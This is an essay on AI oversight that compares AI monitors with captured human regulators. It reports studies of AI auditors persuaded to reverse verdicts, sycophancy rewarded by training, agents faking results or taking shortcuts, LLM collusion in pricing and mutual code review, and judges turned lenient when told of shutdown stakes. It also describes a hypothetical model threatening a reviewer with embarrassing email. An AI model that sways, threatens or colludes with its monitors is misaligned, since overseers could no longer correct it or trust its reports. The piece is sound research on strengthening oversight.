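In December 2025 more than 100 employees of the US Department of Transportation attended a demonstration of how Google's AI model Gemini could write regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Given a topic from the audience, Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would have become law. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread.

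The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said the department didn't need perfect rules, or even very good ones: "We want good enough." The department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished FAA rule. It had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since President Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers.

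Under this plan the staff would be Gemini's overseers, and they would depend on it for much of what they knew about a draft. Proofreading can catch a wrong date, but staff can notice that a draft leaves out a hazard only if they already know about the hazard, and officials often learn about hazards by writing the rule themselves. As the legal scholar Bridget Dooling says, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

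Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, quotes Dooling's remark and suggests that agencies treat AI models like junior employees. Ascher advises against using a model for work that would take as long to check as to do. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court case much more easily than a claim that it is consistent with every relevant case.

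The speed of AI drafting makes this worse. If reviewers have 1,000 hours a month and a proper check takes 50 hours, they can check 20 drafts. If Gemini writes 100 drafts and managers send them all for review, reviewers have ten hours for each. Wagner described agencies struggling with more material than they could read, but here the agency would produce the excess itself. Ascher thinks the time staff have for review should limit how much an agency uses AI.

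The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has since issued a policy on its staff's use of AI, dated 26 August, though the published copy gives its effective date only as "JULY XX, 2026". When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The policy doesn't specify how long the review should take or what it should cover.

The policy also requires the department to destroy prompts and outputs after seven days, though staff must first file any that count as official records. Ascher recommends showing reviewers the prompts behind a draft, because a prompt can lead a model to the conclusion its user wants. Reviewers could see the prompts during the first week, but a court examining the rule a year later might have only the finished text unless somebody had filed the rest. Courts ask whether an agency reasoned from the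 evidence to its decision, and Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute told a panel that AI could make this hard to show, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

Outsiders already have trouble finding out how agencies use AI. In October 2025, a student advocacy group sued to make the Education Department disclose how much it had used AI in rulemaking, according to Skerry's memo *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026). Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, but the difficulty of getting this information doesn't depend on that view.

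Some uses are older and less worrying. Government Executive reports that, according to Coglianese, agencies have used AI for years to sort public comments, which contractors once did by photocopying the comments and cutting them up. But AI also makes comments easy to produce. Skerry cites a Southern Californian air pollution authority that rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments opposing it. Somebody used AI to influence a regulator, which is different from an AI system influencing its own overseers, and the authority might have rejected the plan anyway.

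The Transportation Department's plan is good evidence that officials may come to depend on an AI model, but not that the model's drafts favour anyone. People would have reason to look for a slant even if nobody intended one, because Google's parent company also owns Waymo, whose driverless cars the department regulates. Google gave ProPublica no comment, and the department didn't respond.

### An AI auditor that changed its verdict

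Organisations short of human reviewers can use one AI model to check another. In 2026 the writer Rohit Krishnan tested whether a model could sway its AI auditor just by explaining itself, and published the results as *Who Audits the Auditors?* in Strange Loop Canon.

Krishnan ran 150 cases about purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and disclosure of AI models' weaknesses. In each, one model (the actor) had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy a condition in the policy it had to follow. The actor wrote up the decision, and an auditor gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the experiment, the actor replied to the auditor's objections before the auditor gave a final verdict. A scorer checked whether the reply contained any new evidence that the rules allowed.

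In about one case in eight, the auditor changed an unfavourable verdict to "compliant" or "compliant with caveats" although the actor had supplied no new evidence. When the actor couldn't reply, this happened in none of 25 cases. The replies probably mattered, because if they made no difference and the true rate was 12 per cent throughout, zero in 25 would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether the actor's arguments persuaded the auditor or whether any reply would have had the same effect. Giving some auditors an irrelevant reply would help to separate these explanations.

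Krishnan then reminded the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or a polished explanation in place of evidence. False verdicts of this kind fell from 12 to 4 per cent. If each group had 25 cases, that would be a fall from three to one, which could easily be chance. The remaining failures all involved disclosing models' weaknesses, especially where the actor could read the auditor's full reasoning and reply to the exact point in doubt.

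Some of the reversals may have been correct. In one case, an AI model passed its overall test but did worse for a group of small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness mattered unless the developer had disclosed it or had an approved way to deal with it. The actor admitted the gap and argued for certification with explicit disclosure. If the auditor made disclosure a condition of certification, "compliant with caveats" could be a sensible reading of the policy. If it certified the model on a promise to disclose later, the policy's condition still wasn't met. Krishnan's scoring counts either outcome as a failure.

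An argument can also correct a mistake without adding any evidence, for example by pointing out that the auditor has misread a rule. Krishnan accepts this, but built every case so that the evidence fell short, so the simulation could record the harm from replies but none of the benefit. If an auditor had 100 sound objections and 100 mistaken ones, and replies made it drop 12 of the sound ones and 30 of the mistaken ones, it would make fewer errors overall. But it might still do more harm if approving a dangerous system is worse than delaying a safe one.

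Under a rule Krishnan suggests, an auditor that objects because a condition isn't met should later approve only if the actor supplies evidence that meets it, or if the auditor explains why the condition no longer applies. Every reversal would then have a written reason that a person could check. But somebody would have to decide in advance what counts as new evidence, and Krishnan doubts that anyone could foresee every case.

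Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, the auditor in this simulation earned no fees and had no client to lose, so an explanation alone seems to have weakened the check. That makes the result useful for the argument from precedent. But it comes from one simulation with borderline cases, so it can't show how often auditors would give way in ordinary work.

### How training can reward convincing answers

Developers who train a model on raters' approval have commonly used a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answers the raters would prefer. If raters mistake convincing answers for correct ones, the preference model can learn the same mistake.

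A simple example shows when this matters. On a set of hard questions, a model is right half the time whatever its tone. Raters approve 60 per cent of its answers when it admits its doubts. When it sounds certain, they approve 90 per cent of the right answers and every wrong answer whose mistake they miss. If they miss half of the mistakes, they approve

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

of the confident answers. Training would then make the model sound more certain without making it right more often. If raters caught 80 per cent of the mistakes, they would approve only 55 per cent of the confident answers, and training would favour admitting doubt. The switch comes when they catch 70 per cent.

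Research from 2023 found that human feedback can encourage models to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of accuracy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They used an automated tool to look for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values.

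Even the most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, Claude had confirmed users' elaborate beliefs that people were persecuting them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than usual. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier response higher.

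One would expect this pattern if approval can reward the wrong answers, but it doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. People who rate their conversations may differ from those who don't, and raters may have liked the answers for other reasons. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. They also point out that many people may simply want to defer.

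Developers now use other methods alongside human feedback, such as training on written principles. Professional raters may also catch more mistakes than ordinary users, but in the example this would help only if they caught more than 70 per cent of them. They are likely to catch a smaller share as models take on work that few people can check. A model trained by such raters could become accurate on the questions they can check but learn only to sound convincing on the rest.

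### Reviewers who come to trust the system

Reviewers may also pay less attention as a model improves. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that a reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice.

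| | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 tasks | 100 | 20 |
| Share the reviewer catches | 90% | 40% |
| Errors that remain | 10 | 12 |

In this example, the agent makes one fifth as many errors, but slightly more errors remain uncorrected. A reviewer who still caught 60 per cent would miss only eight, so complacency has to be severe to cancel out the improvement. The fieldwork shows how reviewers can miss errors but doesn't measure how often they do. In some of the laboratory's tests, an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

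Passi and Singh say reviewers need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in before a mistake spreads. A pause button is little use to a reviewer who can't tell when to press it. They also want organisations to give reviewers time, training and authority, since reviewers who lack these mainly serve to take the blame.

Reviewers who rarely do a task themselves may also lose the skill they need to check it, just as the FAA's engineers could lose practice when the agency delegated work to manufacturers. Not every lost skill matters, and Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. Losing a skill is more serious when an overseer has no other way to tell that the system is wrong.

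Cultural capture is the hardest part of the precedent to apply. Of Kwak's three channels, status seems to apply best, because a model that writes fluently and confidently may get the deference that a famous economist gets. Sharma and colleagues found users who gave Claude titles such as "Master" and told it "you know better than me", in exchanges that sometimes ran to more than 100 messages. But these were private users, some asking about their relationships or money, and they are weak evidence about professional reviewers, who have instructions, colleagues and the job of looking for faults. Deferring to a system that is usually right may also be reasonable.

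Something similar to repeated contact can happen to an AI reviewer within a single conversation, even though it has no career or friends in the industry. Ascher describes "contextual drift", in which a model gradually starts treating a user's assumptions as established facts. While a human examiner may need years away from a bank to see it afresh, an AI reviewer needs only a new conversation, as long as nobody copies the old assumptions into it.

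An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own, which would matter when a developer uses one version of a model to grade another. A judge might prefer its own model's answers because they are better, so a fairer test would use answers known to be wrong. If the judge approved 20 of 100 wrong answers from its own family of models, but only 10 of 100 equally obvious mistakes from other models, it would be too lenient toward its own family. It might be favouring a familiar style, or it might have the same gaps in knowledge as the model it was grading. Removing the models' names would fix neither problem. Using a judge from another developer might help with both, though models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

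### What developers can do that agencies can't

A developer can copy an AI model and run the same case as often as it likes, changing one thing at a time. This let Krishnan compare auditors that received a reply with auditors that didn't. By contrast, the FAA couldn't repeat its certification of the 737 MAX with different engineers who had never heard Boeing's arguments.

Running several copies of an auditor also reduces random errors. If each of three auditors independently had a 12 per cent chance of wrongly changing its verdict, two or more would do so only about 4 per cent of the time. Ascher likewise recommends asking a model the same question more than once. But if one persuasive argument misleads every copy, their agreement will make the wrong verdict look more reliable.

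Developers can also test reviewers blind by planting 50 errors in a set of answers and hiding the model's explanations from half of the reviewers. If those reviewers found 45 errors and the others found only 35, the explanations would be making the check worse. An agency could test its own staff by planting errors in AI-written drafts. Ascher also suggests giving a model the comments on an old rule and comparing its summary with the one that staff wrote at the time. These tests measure reviewers on known errors, so they may miss mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

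Retraining is a more powerful remedy than anything a regulator can do to a firm, because it lets a developer change a model's behaviour directly. Prosecutors could seek a fine from Boeing and Congress could change the law, but neither could alter what Boeing's managers were inclined to say. But if the new training relies on the same raters, it may reward the same convincing mistakes or teach the model to make them less obvious. Retraining also can't restore a skill that human reviewers have lost.

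A model may also have no stake in the outcome. Boeing stood to lose money if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, so if one attempt to influence the FAA failed, it had a reason to try another. A model that has merely learned a persuasive style has no such reason, and better raters might be enough to correct it. Unplanned drift is therefore easier to fix than a company's deliberate campaign, but it can still happen, because training can reward persuasive answers whether or not the model has a stake in the outcome.

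If users prefer flattering answers, a developer has an interest in keeping them, because it may lose customers by training them away. Agencies that buy AI systems are in an even weaker position. The Transportation Department can rerun Gemini and test its drafts, but it has to rely on Google to retrain the model. The ability to rerun, test and retrain a model therefore weakens the argument from precedent most when a developer oversees its own model and wants a strict check, and less when a government depends on someone else's model.

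### Gradual disempowerment

Similar drift could affect much more than the people who check AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and government through a series of small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment.

The argument starts from the idea that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and governments needed officials, so both had to take some account of what those people wanted. As AI systems replace human work and judgement, institutions will have less reason to do so. Competition will push them to replace people, because those that refuse may fall behind. People who lose influence in one area could then find it harder to resist losing it in another. This could happen without any AI system planning it, and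 each step may look like an ordinary gain in efficiency.

At a conference in January 2026, Justin Ubert, a Transportation Department official, said that many people saw humans as a "choke point" that slowed AI down. He predicted that people would eventually only monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", according to ProPublica.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and a well-aligned AI system (one that reliably acts on the right goals) might govern better. Refusing to hand over control could then be a serious mistake. The essay also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared.

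*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a formal model of a person who takes advice from an AI system whose influence can grow over time. It compares what the person could have achieved alone with what happens after the advice, judging both by the person's original goals. Under the model's assumptions, the result that the person can guarantee by their own choices gets worse as the adviser's influence grows, even if their goals stay the same.

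In a much simpler version, an official working alone gets 80 of 100 decisions right. The official then starts to follow an AI adviser automatically in half of the cases. If the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, the total rises to

0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 95 = 87.5.

The official now gets better results but can guarantee only 40 right decisions, because the other half of the decisions depend on the adviser. If a later version of the adviser is right only half the time, the total falls to 65. The objection is persuasive as long as the adviser stays good or the official can stop following it, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about cases where neither is true.

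Keeping formal authority might not be enough to keep control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend the money. But Charles I fought a civil war over royal power and was executed, which gives some support to the view that people who are losing power notice and tend to resist. Resistance would be harder if the government no longer depended on their work.

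The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or not, that technological progress will continue without interruption. A long pause would give institutions time to adapt, but it wouldn't by itself give people back control of decisions they had already handed over.

So far there is much less evidence for gradual disempowerment than for any one of the mechanisms it relies on. Sharma and colleagues' study measured risks in single conversations, and most showed no serious risk. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both that study and the paper with Kulveit. They think people may first lose influence while working alongside AI assistants, because a team that relies heavily on AI could outcompete people working alone even if its output no longer reflected its human members'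 values.

Dealing with problems as they appear requires somebody to notice them. The Civil Aeronautics Board did not control flights within California, so fares on those flights showed how much its regulation was costing passengers elsewhere. A government that uses AI to write its rules could keep a similar basis for comparison by having experienced staff write a few rules without AI.

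## Influence by bargain: what an AI system could offer or threaten

An AI system can sway its overseers with persuasive answers without giving them anything in return. The models of collusion between firms and supervisors suggest that it can bargain for an overseer's silence only if the overseer has evidence to hide and either wants something the system can provide or fears something it can do. Under these models, each side must also have a reason to trust the other.

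### Evidence that only one overseer sees

A developer can record everything its model writes and every tool it uses, so bad behaviour can still be found even if an overseer doesn't report it. But people have time to read very few of these records. Suppose an AI monitor reads a million transcripts a day and staff reread one in a thousand, chosen at random. If the monitor ignores a bad transcript, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody else will see it. The monitor's silence is then almost as valuable to the model it oversees as the silence of an inspector who visits a mine alone is to the mine's owner.

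If a second monitor read every transcript and independently caught 70 per cent of the problems, the first monitor's failure to report them would hide only the other 30 per cent. A copy of the first monitor would help less, because it would probably leave the same problems unreported.

The system under review may also be unable to make its offer in private. A mine owner can take an inspector to dinner, but a model may have no way to reach its monitor except through the transcript the monitor is reading. Anyone who rereads the transcript will then find the offer along with the evidence.

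### A human reviewer at an AI company

Suppose a developer employs a reviewer to test a model before release, and she discovers that it sometimes fakes its results. Reporting this would delay the release by a month. She would lose a $20,000 bonus for finishing on time, her shares in the company might fall, and her manager has hinted that people who cause delays don't get promoted.

The employee who found the fault has strong reasons to keep quiet, but none of them comes from the model. If the company replaced the model with another that had the same fault, her bonus, shares and manager would be the same. If the company paid her $20,000 for each serious fault she found, she would have a good reason to speak up, even though the model hadn't changed. Her silence might help the company mislead its customers or a government, but then the company would be influencing them, not the model.

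The model has little of its own to offer its overseer. It could do some of her work, but she can already ask it to. A threat is more plausible than a bribe. If the developer had let the model read staff email, it might find something embarrassing about her and threaten to send it to her colleagues. But the developer decides whether the model can read or send email, and she can report the threat to people who can shut the model down. The Argentine officials who feared lawsuits from banks had no such power over the banks.

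### One AI system checking another

An AI monitor in the reviewer's place has no salary, shares or career, and no prospect of a job at a law firm. Most of the rewards that Laffont and Tirole listed therefore don't apply to it.

An experiment with AI auditors suggests that pretend careers are a poor substitute for real ones. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) gave large language models (LLMs), the technology behind assistants such as Claude and Gemini, the role of an associate at an audit firm. Each model estimated a figure in a client's accounts. Wang then told it that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low, but gave it no new evidence. In some versions, the partner in charge also mentioned a coming promotion, or the client's finance chief mentioned a job opening.

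Across 12 model settings and 9,050 trials, these hints never made the models more willing to change their estimates. Compared with an irrelevant remark of similar length, a hint made them 41 percentage points more likely to refer the matter to somebody else and 59 points more likely to mention a threat to their independence. Yet the models often gave way when the partner simply disagreed and offered nothing, with a significant effect on their estimates in nine of the 12 settings.

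The test may make AI auditors look harder to bribe than they are. The hints closely resembled the conflicts of interest that auditors' ethics codes describe, and a promotion can't benefit a model that will never hold the job. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered 12 models secret tools for colluding with one another. Agents sometimes acknowledged that a tool was unfair and took it anyway. The paper warns that an agent that refuses a tool described as unfair may accept the same tool without that description.

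Something other than pay might influence a monitor. Developers often train monitors with scores, and training reinforces behaviour that scores well. Two systems that check each other can each approve the other's work. A monitor might also respond to what will happen to the system it is judging. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three AI judges that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under review. Over 18,240 judgments, the judges tended to become more lenient. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30 per cent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences.

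The models under review had promised those judges nothing, so this was not a bargain. But a model could try to get the same effect by telling its judge what was at stake. A developer can make this harder by not telling judges how it will use their scores, and by removing such appeals from the text the judges read.

### Whether an AI system has anything to bargain for

A sceptic would say there is no point looking for a substitute for pay, because a bargain needs parties with lasting interests. Wang reasons that a language-model agent has nothing to gain or lose, so other people's opinions can influence it only as information. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) also notes that AI systems don't stay the same, since people copy, modify and retire them. If a developer runs 1,000 copies of a monitor and deletes them all in the evening, it is hard to say which copy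 could collect a bribe or how it could use one.

One reply is that AI systems can collude without having interests in the ordinary sense. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) say that a system has an incentive to do whatever training makes it more likely to do, whether or not it reasons about rewards. If developers train two systems together, and both score better when each overlooks the other's mistakes, the systems may end up behaving as if they had made a deal.

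This reply works for habits that training has rewarded many times. It doesn't explain why a monitor would accept a new offer in the middle of a conversation, and on that point the sceptic has the better argument. But an agent's task can also give it a temporary interest. If a user tells an agent to make as much money as possible, the agent has a reason to bargain for money until the task ends.

### Delivering a payment

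Until recently, an AI system could deliver little except text. By late 2026, consumer agents could also send email and make purchases through accounts their users had connected. An agent could therefore deliver a reward itself, but it would be spending the user's money, and the user might notice.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when they can pay one another. Each simulation covered a year and usually had four agents running competing vending-machine businesses. Each agent began with $500 and could send the others email, money and goods. The researchers classified 12.6 per cent of the 2,583 emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails made false claims and 21 per cent involved collusion,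 so threats and manipulation together accounted for only about 14 per cent.

When agents promised to transfer money or goods, they kept 57 per cent of the promises they made in misaligned emails and 32 per cent of those they made in ordinary emails. They also made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. These agents could keep a bargain, but an overseer who had to hide evidence before the money arrived would have been taking a large risk.

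None of these payments was for an overseer's silence. A bribe also can't reward an AI monitor unless the developer has given the monitor an account to receive it and a task for which money is useful.

### Promises between systems that forget

A firm can build a reputation because it outlasts each deal. Many AI systems, however, start every conversation with no memory of the last one, and developers regularly replace them with new versions. Under De Chiara and Schwarz's formula, the firm in the earlier example, which valued next period's profits at 80 per cent of this period's, could credibly promise a supervisor at most 25. Suppose an AI system takes the firm's place, and there is an even chance that its developer will replace it before the next period with a version that ignores old promises. Future gains are then worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, of their face value, and the most the system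 can credibly promise falls to about 11. If it forgets everything after each conversation and nothing else preserves the deal, it cannot credibly promise anything.

Outside arrangements can take the place of memory in making a promise credible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists reputation systems, trusted third parties, contracts and hardware as ways to do this. For instance, a program could release a payment automatically once a monitor filed a clean report. Such arrangements can also make threats credible, since a program would carry out a threat even if doing so harmed the group behind it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that, for this reason, AI systems' ability to make commitments could enable extortion.

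Copies of the same model may need less help to trust each other's promises, because each can expect the other to act as it would. People have another reason to distrust a promise from a very capable system. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* observes that any device for enforcing the promise would have to bind a party that might later be clever enough to get around it.

### Collusion in simulated markets

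Language models can cooperate at other people's expense without making any promise. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) created markets with two firms and had a model set each firm's price for 300 periods. They told the models to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The models couldn't talk to each other, and their only memory was a record of the last 100 periods and the notes they had written for themselves.

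The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the prompt that repeated the goal of profit, the firms together earned almost as much as a monopolist would have. Prices were lower with the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. When the researchers replaced a model's notes with a warning about price wars, the model charged more, so written notes can help sustain cooperation between systems that have no other memory.

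Differences between the firms can weaken this cooperation. In experiments reported in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two agents that planned for the long term charged 22 per cent more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10 per cent when one of them planned only for the short term, and to 7 per cent when one had less information about past prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference. The number of agents also mattered. With three that planned for the long term, the increase was 36 per cent, but it was only 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five.

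Using models from different companies does not reliably reduce collusion. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested 11 combinations of four cheap models in markets with four firms, running each combination 20 times. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 the monopoly profit, markets with only Claude models scored 79, those with only Gemini models 72, and those with only DeepSeek models 24. Firms in markets with only OpenAI's GPT models gained nothing, because they raised prices so far that customers left. Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average. The only exception was the market in which each firm used a different model.

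These games are only a partial guide to oversight. Every firm in a market gains from high prices, can see what its rivals charge, and can punish a rival by cutting its own price. A monitor gains nothing from leniency unless somebody has arranged a reward, and the system it checks may never see its report. The firms also have no evidence to hide.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) did include an overseer. Sellers could message one another, and an AI system scored the messages for signs of collusion. As punishment, sellers could then send only five characters at a time. According to Cahyono's *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the combination of scoring and punishment reduced coordination. But the overseer was outside the group of colluding sellers, and the experiment did not test whether the sellers could win it over.

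### Two AI systems that approve each other's work

Cahyono's own experiment is closer to a deal between an overseer and the system it checks. Two agents each examined a piece of code, then accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule was to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete log. The logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but a message could hold only 200, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. But an agent earned 10 points whenever its verdict matched the quality of the work, and accepting usually earned more than rejecting.

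Fresh agents tended to reject each other's work at first, but many pairs later began to accept it. Cahyono called this collusion. Cahyono saved 45 pairs once both agents had accepted in two episodes, then resumed each pair under different conditions.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
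| Agents learned that the reward had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for breaking the rule | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message explaining it | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner, and the reward continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| New partner, and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, and the reward stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often both agents accepted. The habit clearly outlasted the reward that produced it. But the word "collusion" overstates the evidence of a bargain. Only nine of the 45 pairs had made an explicit agreement, and the agents earned points for accurate verdicts, not lenient ones. When Cahyono let the complete logs through and planted faulty work, the agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. They had learned to skip a check they couldn't carry out, and there is little sign that they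 were protecting each other.

### Remedies for AI monitors

Tirole's remedy was to pay a supervisor for evidence. Agarwal and Lin's team tested something similar by training one model to write code and another to find its mistakes. A difficulty is that a monitor has less to find as the other system improves, so training may teach it to stop looking. Suppose a correct warning earns the monitor 10 points, a false alarm costs 5, and each warning costs 1 to investigate. Issuing a warning pays only if the chance that the work is sound is below

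(10 − 1) / (10 + 5) = 60%.

If a correct warning earned 100 points, the limit would rise to 94 per cent.

The researchers therefore varied the rewards during training. With varied rewards, the share of problems the coding model got wrong fell from 62 to 29 per cent, whereas it stayed at about 60 per cent when the rewards were fixed. They trained each version only once. The model also made fewer mistakes on a separate set of problems, partly because it declined to answer much more often. The coding model had no way to reward its monitor, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewards for honesty can outweigh a bribe.

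Another approach is to pay colluding agents to inform on one another. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) required agents to pay a deposit. An agent lost its deposit if another agent exposed it, and the money could fund the informer's reward. Informers also put down a deposit, which they lost if their report was false. In simulations and tests with physical machines, the system performed about as well as it did without collusion. The design assumes that agents respond to payoffs, but an unexplained penalty barely changed what Cahyono's agents did.

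Telling agents not to collude may do even less. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of AI-run firms that chose how much to produce. Lee reports that outside enforcement reduced collusion between them, but a ban in the prompt did not.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) suggests rotating AI monitors, as agencies rotate inspectors. The closest test is Cahyono's experiment, which replaced one of two colluding agents with a newcomer. The swap ended collusion if the reward had already stopped. While the reward continued, the remaining agent kept accepting and the newcomer often learned to do the same. Choosing a newcomer from another company didn't prevent this, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs.

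A developer that rotates monitors also has to decide which records the new monitor can see. Cahyono deleted one type of record at a time: the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons given with each verdict. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted record. Clearing a monitor's conversation may therefore do little to prevent collusion if its notes remain.

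Penalties require a target with a lasting identity. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could escape a sanction on "Model A" by releasing a slightly altered "Model A.1".

They also recommend that the team responsible for an AI system's performance shouldn't control the thresholds for detecting collusion. This resembles the Gujarat rule that stopped factories from choosing their auditors. However, none of these experiments let an AI system choose its monitor. A developer could test the rule by letting some models pick from several monitors after seeing their past verdicts, assigning monitors to other models at random, and then rechecking a sample of the work. But the developer usually chooses the monitor, and a manager who wants an early release may prefer a lenient one.
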